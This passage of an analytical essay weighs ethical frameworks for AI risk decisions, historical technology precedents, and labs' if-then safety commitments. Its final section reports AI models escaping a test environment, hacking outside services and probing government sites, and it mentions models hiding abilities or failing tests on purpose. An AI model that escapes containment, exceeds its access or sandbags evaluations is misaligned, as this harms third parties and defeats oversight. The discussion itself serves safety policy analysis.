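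They disagree about how to measure complaints when the outcome is uncertain. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses an example by the philosopher Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
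- Vaccine 3 gives 999,000 children full health but can't save 1,000 others, whose names the doctors know.

Frick measures complaints ex ante, by each child's prospects when the doctors choose. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 1 has an expected value of 8 for each child and Vaccine 2 has 9.99. The doctors can therefore tell every family that Vaccine 2 is in their child's interest. They can't say this about Vaccine 3 to the families of the 1,000 children they know it will fail.

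Other contractualists measure complaints ex post, by what people will suffer in the end. About 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, and at least one almost certainly will. That child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg, so the doctors should use Vaccine 1.

This approach could forbid many ordinary activities, such as air travel and building work, because they also kill a few people who can't be named in advance. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are disguised ways of adding up harms, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to everyday risks.

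Rüger thinks Frick's approach has its own unacceptable result. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one with weaker glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, disfiguring those people and leaving them with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see who is in the weak box, that person has by far the strongest complaint, so you should save them. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if he shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's approach then favours the killing merely because you can't see who would die.

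*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* defends giving some priority to identifiable people, arguing that only actual people can demand a justification. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen seeks a middle position that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

The ex post argument against Vaccine 2 doesn't carry over directly to AI. Vaccine 2 involves a million separate risks, so someone will almost certainly die. But if Proceed has a 10% chance of killing everyone, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies in this way, so contractualists must still decide how much to discount an uncertain complaint.

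Frick's approach gives clearer guidance but needs probabilities. Suppose successful AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, and a failed launch would kill everyone. A child has 80 years left without AI, and a patient has five. If complaints depend only on expected years of life, the strongest complaint changes hands at a risk of 32%:

| Risk from launching | Child's loss if people launch | Patient's loss if they don't | Stronger complaint |
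|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 years | 12.5 years | Patient's |
| 40% | 20 years | 10 years | Child's |

A contractualist would therefore launch at a 30% risk and refuse at 40%, regardless of how many children or patients there were. But people can't agree on whose complaint is stronger if they disagree about the risk.

### What a responsible person would do

Virtue ethicists ask how a person of good character would act. Athanassoulis and Ross (2010), in *A virtue ethical account of making decisions about risk*, argue that ethical judgements about risk should focus on whether the decision to take the risk was reasonable, not on what happens afterwards. Clifford judged the shipowner similarly.

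This suits deep uncertainty well, because people can often judge how someone decides without knowing the probabilities. A responsible AI developer would look for evidence against its own plans, report bad test results and take the interests of outsiders seriously. A developer that did none of these things would act wrongly even if state A turned out to be true.

Virtue ethics is less useful for choosing a row in the running table. Structure, a trade magazine for structural engineers, notes that Athanassoulis and Ross concede that a formula for deciding what to risk would be convenient. Two honest and careful people could examine the same evidence and favour different acts, one out of compassion for patients who need new medicines and the other out of concern for everyone a catastrophe would kill.

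### Häggström's taxi

Olle Häggström, who criticised Bostrom's timing paper, applies several of these ideas to AI companies in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). The paper begins with a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump the gap in a bridge that has started to open. Any sensible family would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

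Häggström compares this with the decision then facing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about whether to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint: nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI, the stakes are vastly greater, and the taxi driver at least asks permission.

Häggström doesn't demand zero risk, since even crossing a street might start a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. He uses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea of a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson's is 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own, but he puts the current risk well into double digits and thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. He argues that present safety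 tests can't show this, partly because a capable system might hide its abilities.

He also warns against applying a 2% limit separately to every new model. After 35 releases with a 2% risk each, the chance of survival would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

Häggström accepts that the medical standard of consent doesn't fit, because if every person had a veto, nobody could carry out a large engineering project. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He concludes that without that consent, and without meaningful guarantees of safety, the companies' race to build ever more powerful AI is "morally impermissible".

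OpenAI released GPT-5 soon afterwards, and no such catastrophe followed. That alone does not refute Häggström's argument, just as a successful jump would not show that the taxi driver was right.

A better reply is that the taxi case leaves out what people could lose by refusing. If one passenger were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the bridge, a 1% risk might well be worth taking. Häggström acknowledges that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but he doesn't weigh the deaths that more advanced AI might prevent. Decker argues the opposite side in the blog post *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observing that people already raise each other's risk of death by driving to work or passing on the flu. Decker concludes that risking other people's lives can't settle the matter by itself, so the argument has to turn to the numbers.

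Häggström can accept this and still object to the companies' conduct, because most drivers have good evidence that a journey is very unlikely to kill anyone. His demand that developers provide such evidence doesn't depend on his own estimate. But if by "meaningful guarantees" he means proof that no catastrophe will happen, he has adopted the super-strong precautionary principle. If he means a risk below some figure, he has to state the figure.

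The demand for consent also applies to halting AI development, since patients who would die without new medicines haven't agreed to wait. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one can treat developing AI and halting it differently, but many consequentialists would not. A vote would give either policy more legitimacy, though a majority in one country can't consent on behalf of people elsewhere.

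### Choosing between frameworks under moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which ethical framework is correct. Someone might find consequentialism more convincing than a rights-based view but think either could be right. Suppose they have a credence of 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in another, and the theories rate two acts as follows:

| | First theory (0.6) | Second theory (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
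|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −50 | −14 |
| Slow | 8 | 0 | 4.8 |

The simplest method is to follow the more likely theory, which favors Proceed. But Proceed is only slightly better than Slow under the first theory, and terribly wrong under the second. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend another method, which multiplies an act's "choiceworthiness" under each theory by the credence in that theory and adds the results. Proceed scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14 and Slow scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8, so this method favors Slow.

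The calculation assumes that a point means the same in both theories. One theory might count years of life while the other measures how seriously an act violates someone's rights, and nobody knows how many years of life equal one violation. If a point in the second theory were worth less than 6% of a point in the first, Proceed would win. Some theories don't use points and instead forbid certain acts. Treating a forbidden act as infinitely bad would let a theory with a credence of 0.001 override all the others.

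One response is to rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst acts is the same size in each. If there are only two acts, the gap between them is then the same under every theory, so the method always follows the more probable theory and again picks Proceed. Adding a third act can change the ranking, which gives people a reason to argue over which acts to include in the table.

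In 2009 Bostrom described a "moral parliament", an idea he had been developing with Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain over a range of issues before they vote. Here the first theory has 60 of the 100 delegates, enough to pass Proceed. But Slow scores only a little lower under that theory, so its delegates might agree to Slow in return for support on something they care about more, such as funding for medical research. Delegates only have to weigh the issues against each other under their own theory, without comparing their points with the other side's.

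Suppose the parliament settles disagreements by a lottery in which each act's chance equals its share of the votes. A 60% chance of Proceed and a 40% chance of Slow scores 9.2 under the first theory and −30 under the second. Both groups of delegates would prefer a slightly faster version of Slow that scored 9.3 and −5. The parliament can therefore find compromises that would be missed by following only the likelier theory.

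A moral parliament is hypothetical, so someone has to imagine the bargaining, and the result may depend on the voting rules and who sets the agenda. The credences are also hard to defend, because nobody can check whether a credence of 0.6 in consequentialism was too high, whereas forecasters can check some of their predictions about AI. People may also be uncertain about which method for handling moral uncertainty is correct, and using another method to settle that question raises the same problem again.

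### Keeping options open for a long reflection

Humanity could put off choosing an ethical framework until it reaches a safe position, then take as long as it needs to work out what is valuable. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), call this period the "long reflection". People would first reduce the risk of extinction to a very low level. They would then avoid irreversible choices, such as permanently handing power to AI systems or to one government, while they debated what kind of future to build.

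The proposal for a long reflection applies option value to ethics. Such a reflection would help people who don't know what to aim for, just as waiting for evidence helps people who don't know whether AI is safe. Extinction would rule out every later correction, and a permanent dictatorship might too, so people with quite different values have a shared reason to avoid both.

But the proposal doesn't cover how a government should reach that safe position. If state C is true, getting there may require a halt. If AI is safe by default and would help protect people from pandemics, developing it quickly could be the better route. So someone who wants a long reflection still needs estimates of the risks of each route.

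A long reflection also isn't neutral between ethical frameworks. Someone who counts only people alive today may object that these people would bear the losses from a centuries-long delay while later generations benefited. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that holding back irreversible change for so long would need something like a world government, which might stop progress or refuse to give up its power. Supporters could answer that only a few kinds of decision would have to wait, but someone would have to decide which ones and enforce the list. That authority could lock in its own values, which the reflection was meant to prevent.

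### Consistency, accountability and truth

An ethical framework supports an act, such as choosing Slow, only given certain principles, credences and values. Anyone who rejects the principles can reject the choice, so adopting a framework partly moves the dispute from whether AI is safe to questions such as whether a company may expose strangers to a 2% chance of death.

This can still be progress, because people can argue about consent without knowing which state is true. They may also find that different frameworks lead them to the same verdict on a particular act. With credences of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, Proceed has a 25% chance of catastrophe. A moderately risk-averse consequentialist would reject it, and so would Aaronson, whose limit is 2%. The two might disagree about what to do instead, since Slow still has a 5% chance of ending almost as badly.

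A framework also helps people treat similar cases consistently. Hansson reports that the most common proposed limits for a negligible risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. A government that holds chemical plants to such limits but lets AI companies impose a risk of one in 100 should be able to explain the difference. Consistency doesn't make a principle good, however, since a minister could consistently ignore every death outside the country.

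Public accountability requires decision-makers to state their reasons to the people affected and answer their objections. Hansson argues that someone must give sufficient reasons for exposing a particular person to a risk, not just show that the risk is acceptable in general. An AI company could publish its Faust parameter, along with its estimate of the risk from its next model and the evidence for that estimate. Critics could then challenge each of these, although the company might still be wrong about all of them.

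Consistency and accountability don't show that the principles are true or the estimates accurate. A government could choose Slow on excellent principles, explain its reasons honestly and still be in state C. Its choice would be justified ex ante only if its credences were reasonable, and an ethical framework can't provide reasonable credences.

People may also change their framework when they dislike its conclusions, as many would after reading Pettigrew's argument about extinction. Hansson defends this kind of adjustment, in which people revise their general values and their judgements about particular risks until the two fit together better. But an AI company could keep revising its principles in the same way until they allowed its next release. Outsiders have more reason to trust principles that the company adopted before it knew what they would allow, especially if it has already given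 up something it wanted because of them.

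## How earlier technological risks were decided without knowing the outcome

Scientists and governments have faced possible catastrophes of unknown likelihood before. They calculated the risk, stopped work while they studied it, or guarded against the worst case. In most cases we now know what happened next, but a good outcome doesn't prove that a decision was justified, so it also matters what people knew when they made it.

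### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would destroy the world. The heat might make hydrogen nuclei in air and water fuse, releasing more heat and starting a chain reaction through the whole atmosphere (Hackaday, *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire*, 2023). Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

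Teller and other physicists tested the idea by calculation. Such a fire can spread only if nuclear reactions release energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. The physicists deliberately overestimated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very readily when they collide. Even so, they found that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions released it at every temperature. The margin was smallest at extreme temperatures, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb they were considering could heat enough air to that point.

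The project's leaders went ahead in secret during a war. In July 1945 they exploded the first bomb in New Mexico, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

Three of the project's scientists set out the calculation in a report that Inside Science dates to 1946, the year after the test. They called a chain reaction unlikely but gave no probability. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. We therefore can't tell from the report how sure the leaders were in July 1945, which is what Rudner wanted to know.

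### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the figure in the report, and P(X | not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

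Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The second half of the formula is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure of one in a billion, so it makes up almost the whole risk. If the catastrophe would kill 6.5 billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from about 6.5 to about 6,500.

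The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Journals withdraw about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many papers also contain errors that don't lead to withdrawal.

An argument can fail because its theory, model or arithmetic is wrong. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs, expected a test called Castle Bravo to have the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. The actual force was 15 million tons. They had underestimated it because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Like the scientists who had concluded that the air would not ignite, those who made this estimate were experts who knew that the stakes were high.

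Doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, but when the reported figure is close to zero, almost any other figure is higher. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out, as in Greaves's simple cases.

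The formula's weak point is that nobody can estimate P(X | not A) well. People can use the formula to show that a tiny figure is unreliable, but not to calculate a reliable one. It makes little difference to someone who already puts the risk from AI at 10%, but it would matter if a developer claimed that its next system had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe.

### The safety of particle colliders

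In 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State started a collider, a machine that smashes particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself.

The laboratory relied on a safety review by physicists. Their main evidence was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions on the Moon and elsewhere in space, many with much more energy, and the Moon and stars have survived. One analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the reported risk.

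In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their new estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The laboratory had unknowingly relied on a faulty argument for five years, although correcting it revealed no danger.

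Before CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, started the more powerful Large Hadron Collider in 2008, the main fear was that it would create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each designed to hold if the previous one failed:

- Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If it lasted, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made similar charged black holes, which the Earth would have stopped and survived.
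- If it lasted and lost its charge, it would either grow too slowly to matter or grow quickly. If it grew quickly, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this design because all three arguments would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail. They still thought CERN needed more than its latest safety report. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the report had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument for a figure that low.

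CERN went ahead, and no disaster followed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure is the probability of disaster only if the safety argument is correct, and nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. The best evidence for safety was the billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, and AI developers have no similar evidence.

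### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Nobody knew whether, for example, a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus could spread and make people ill. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would use DNA from viruses that cause cancer or infect animals. No law required this, but scientists seem to have complied.

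In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA research. They couldn't estimate its risk, but they agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the suspected danger. These ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. They continued to rule out the most dangerous work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

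Conditions favoured this adaptive plan. The halt lasted only seven months, scientists could test many of the risks in a laboratory, and they could tighten the rules again if they found a danger. The technique has caused no known epidemic, and scientists soon used it to make human insulin for people with diabetes.

The good result doesn't show that the pause was necessary. James Watson, who signed the letter, later regretted it as an overreaction. The process also wasn't very democratic, because most of the people setting the rules worked in the field, and they left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda.

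### Funding pauses for pathogen research

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. This "gain-of-function" research might help people prepare for a dangerous virus, but an escaped virus could start a pandemic. Accidents at government laboratories earlier that year had made an escape seem more likely.

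The pause was to last until the government had consulted experts and adopted a new policy, regardless of what officials learned about the risk. NIH lifted it in December 2017, and a panel began to review proposals for the riskiest experiments one by one.

The dispute continued in 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or review dangerous gain-of-function research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Forty projects stopped, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In July 2026 the White House announced that the government would no longer fund seven kinds of experiment, including any that might help a pathogen evade the immune system. Researchers who break the rules can lose access to new federal life-science funding for five years.

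Even some supporters of strict rules dislike the new policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thinks its unclear wording could make it either too loose or too strict in practice. The policy also covers only federally funded research, and extending it to private laboratories would require a vote in Congress. In the twelve years since the first pause, the government has changed its procedure twice, but scientists still disagree about which experiments are worth the risk.

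### The call not to create mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Antibodies and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not work against it, so it could spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

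In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror life and called for a moratorium and a public discussion, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of them had worked on mirror life before deciding against it. Five years earlier, the US National Science Foundation had awarded nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to build mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

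Gardiner's conditions for using maximin fit mirror organisms much better than they fit AI. Nobody has a reliable probability, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people would give up fairly little by never creating a mirror organism. Researchers are interested in mirror molecules as medicines, partly because the molecules last longer in the body, but researchers can make them without making anything alive.

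Deciding which earlier steps to forbid is harder. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes two useful lines of research that could together make a mirror cell possible. One produces mirror molecules, and the other tries to build an ordinary cell from scratch. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that laboratories had already made several of the necessary parts, including enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. Banning all such work would sacrifice many more benefits than banning only the finished organism.

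In July 2026, Ireland found no group known to be trying to create mirror life. The new US policy bars federal funding for it, but Huxiu reports that no government has yet banned it by law. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that lasting prevention must include rival powers, especially China, because a mirror organism made anywhere could endanger everyone.

### Four false alarms in 88 cases

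Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to restrict harmless things. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a report for the European Environment Agency, searched for examples and found 88 that somebody had called false alarms. They accepted a case only if it met two criteria:

- Regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it.
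- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk was not real.

Only four cases passed. The table counts the verdicts in their full list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
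| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base fell ill with a swine flu virus resembling the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution". The previous flu pandemic, in 1968, had cost the United States $3.9 billion. A programme that could prevent a similar loss was worth $135 million if the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%.

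One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer. The head of the federal disease agency thought distribution would then take too long, since the 1957 pandemic had arrived before most of the vaccine was ready. This objection was reasonable, but the meeting's minutes show no real discussion of storing the vaccine. A small British trial soon suggested that the virus was fairly mild, but the programme continued.

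About 40 million people received the vaccine, and the pandemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, six of them fatal. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people, and officials suspended the programme. Hansen and Tickner think the original decision was not obviously wrong, even in hindsight.

The other three false alarms were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, a long delay in approving irradiated food, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 to offset losses from a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted.

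In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised the original version of the study for calling many uncertain risks "real". For example, it sometimes treated a statistical link between a substance and a disease as proof that one caused the other, or took regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Under such criteria, a harmless substance could count as a real risk. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the whole list so that others could try.

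Even with better sorting, the 32 unclear cases could contain many more false alarms, and 4 out of 88 would not be the rate at which precaution goes wrong, because critics chose the 88 cases instead of sampling regulations at random.

The second criterion also makes the most restrictive policies hard to judge. People could show that saccharin was safe because they kept using it. If a government bans a technology before anyone builds it, nobody may ever collect the evidence that would show the ban was a mistake. A permanent halt to advanced AI in state A would be a false alarm with very large losses, but it would probably never appear on such a list.

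### Warnings that people ignored

In most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and its 2001 predecessor, someone gave an early warning and the authorities did too little. Leaded petrol is one example. In 1924, five workers died after exposure to the lead additive at a New Jersey refinery, and public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison everyone else. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research, much of which the industry then paid for. Lead from petrol damaged children's intelligence around the world, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, did not stop until 2021.

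A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Diseases caused by asbestos still kill about 5,000 people there each year.

In both cases, waiting for more research left a profitable product on sale, and the harm took decades to become undeniable. These examples don't show how often early warnings are right, because the agency chose them after the harm was known, and many other warnings came to nothing.

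### What the record cannot show

People can learn from past disasters only if someone survives them. If the first atomic bomb had ignited the air, nobody would be discussing the decision. Anyone looking back will find that humanity survived every past risk, whether those risks were tiny or we were lucky. The record is better evidence about smaller disasters, such as laboratory accidents, because people survive to count them.

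It is fairer to judge the people involved by how they checked their work than by the outcome. The scientists deserve credit for using assumptions that exaggerated the danger at Los Alamos, and for giving three separate arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. Ford's advisers can be faulted for the lack of discussion about stockpiling flu vaccine.

AI also differs from these technologies in ways that affect whether the same procedures would work. CERN could have delayed one machine, losing mainly scientific knowledge. The biologists who paused in 1974 worked in a few laboratories that depended mostly on public grants, and hardly any industry existed to object. No company sells mirror bacteria. AI developers compete across several countries, already have products that people rely on, and would lose income and perhaps their lead if they stopped.

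AI is easier to control than mirror life in one respect, because inspectors have a better chance of finding the chips needed to train the most advanced AI. The RAND strategy on mirror life notes that the materials for making it are available worldwide, so a small group might eventually work unnoticed.

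## Committing in advance to slow or stop

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective step if a stated danger sign appears. The biologists who paused their gene-splicing experiments in 1974 had no products on sale, but an AI developer that saw a serious warning today would have to stop while competing with other developers and after spending heavily on the model. It may find stopping easier if it has decided beforehand what would make it stop. Optimists and pessimists about AI can both make such a promise, because the optimists expect never to have to act on it.

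### Reasons to decide beforehand

Suppose a company has spent a billion dollars training a model when a test suggests that the model hides some of its abilities. A rival plans to launch next week. The managers have strong incentives to dismiss the result as a fluke, much as Clifford's shipowner talked himself out of his doubts. They could have decided how to interpret such a result a year earlier, when they had much less at stake.

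A published rule also lets other people plan. A company might be willing to slow down if its rival did the same, but it can't rely on the rival's private good intentions. Others can rely on a rule most when its maker will have no reason to abandon it later, which was the attraction of Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit.

Agreement can also be easier before anyone knows who will lose from it. Suppose a joint pause is worth 6 points to each of two companies, because it makes a catastrophe less likely, but takes 10 points from whichever is ahead. A company that knows it is ahead would end up 4 points worse off, so it refuses. If each company thinks it has an even chance of being ahead, its expected loss is only 5 points, so each expects to gain 1 point by agreeing. Someone must still hold the leader to the promise once it knows it is ahead. The argument is weaker for AI than it was a few years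 ago, since companies and governments now have a fair idea of who is ahead.

Deciding early means writing the rule when people know least, so a threshold that looks sensible today may later forbid harmless work or allow something dangerous. A company can let itself revise the rule, but if it can do so immediately, it has hardly bound itself. It could instead announce any change publicly and wait several months before the change takes effect.

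### Five parts that can fail

A complete if-then commitment has five parts. A company worried about cyberattacks might choose these:

- Danger sign: the model can break into well-protected computer networks without human help.
- Test: outside testers let it attack ten practice networks.
- Threshold: it gets into at least three.
- Response: the company stops training stronger models until it has a specified set of safeguards.
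- Enforcer: a regulator can order the company to stop.

A company that commits in advance to slow or stop may choose the wrong trigger. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI was also about to give a new model, Astra, its highest rating for dangerous cyber abilities, but Astra played no part in the attack. A rule triggered only by that rating would not have applied to the incident.

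The test may give the wrong answer by chance. A model that could break into 30% of such networks would get into fewer than three of ten practice networks about 38% of the time. Using more practice networks would make this error less likely, but it wouldn't help if the model recognised the test and failed on purpose.

Setting the threshold means choosing between missed dangers and false alarms. The "Slow with a stop" policy described earlier starts like Slow and halts if a test shows that AI is becoming harder to control. Let q be the chance of a timely warning in state C and f the chance of a false alarm in A or B. For someone with credences of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 in the three states, adding the stop to Slow changes the expected value by:

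0.20 × 20q − (0.50 × 50 + 0.30 × 40)f = 4q − 37f

If q is 80%, the stop is worth adding for the first person only if f is below about 8.6%. For the pessimist with credences of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the change is 16q − 9f, so at the same q the stop is worth adding however often the test raises a false alarm. The two could both support an if-then commitment but disagree about where to set the threshold. In this calculation, a false alarm stops development for good. If further tests could end the halt, the first person would accept more false alarms.

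The promised response can be too weak, too slow or too vague to check. If the company enforces its own promise, the people who decide whether to stop have the most to lose by stopping.

### OpenAI's thresholds and pauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold must have safeguards that meet the same standard even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Deciding whether risks are "sufficiently" minimized takes a good deal of judgement, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives the final decision to the company's leaders.

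OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument for this is that one company's restraint protects few people if a rival sells something just as dangerous. But it also allows the least careful company to weaken other companies' commitments.

The Critical threshold was first tested in practice in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical as the reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

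Fortune reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold. The framework's summary requires safeguards during development and doesn't mention a pause, so outsiders could disagree about what the company had promised.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the model's Critical rating. The model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI launched it within two weeks, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. So reaching the highest threshold led to a short pause and stronger safeguards, then a release. That is consistent with the framework if the safeguards were good enough, and it was up to OpenAI to decide whether they were.

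Later that month OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on October 1, after 11 days. Experimental models had used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach outside services.

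OpenAI has since made some of its responses more specific. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. A full "safety case", a structured argument about risk like those made for aircraft and nuclear plants, is still a goal.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and public release. The company now trains models without an internet connection. The training job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)).

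The automatic stop is a small if-then commitment with a clear danger sign and a fixed response, so no executive has to make a hard choice under pressure. It works because people can define "reached the internet" precisely, but nobody has an equally precise sign that a model has become too dangerous to develop further.

### Anthropic's promises and its delay

In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. It separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it commits the company to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports. A promise that a company will keep may be worth more than a stricter one it would abandon, but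 the change also shows how easily a company can rewrite a rule that only it enforces.

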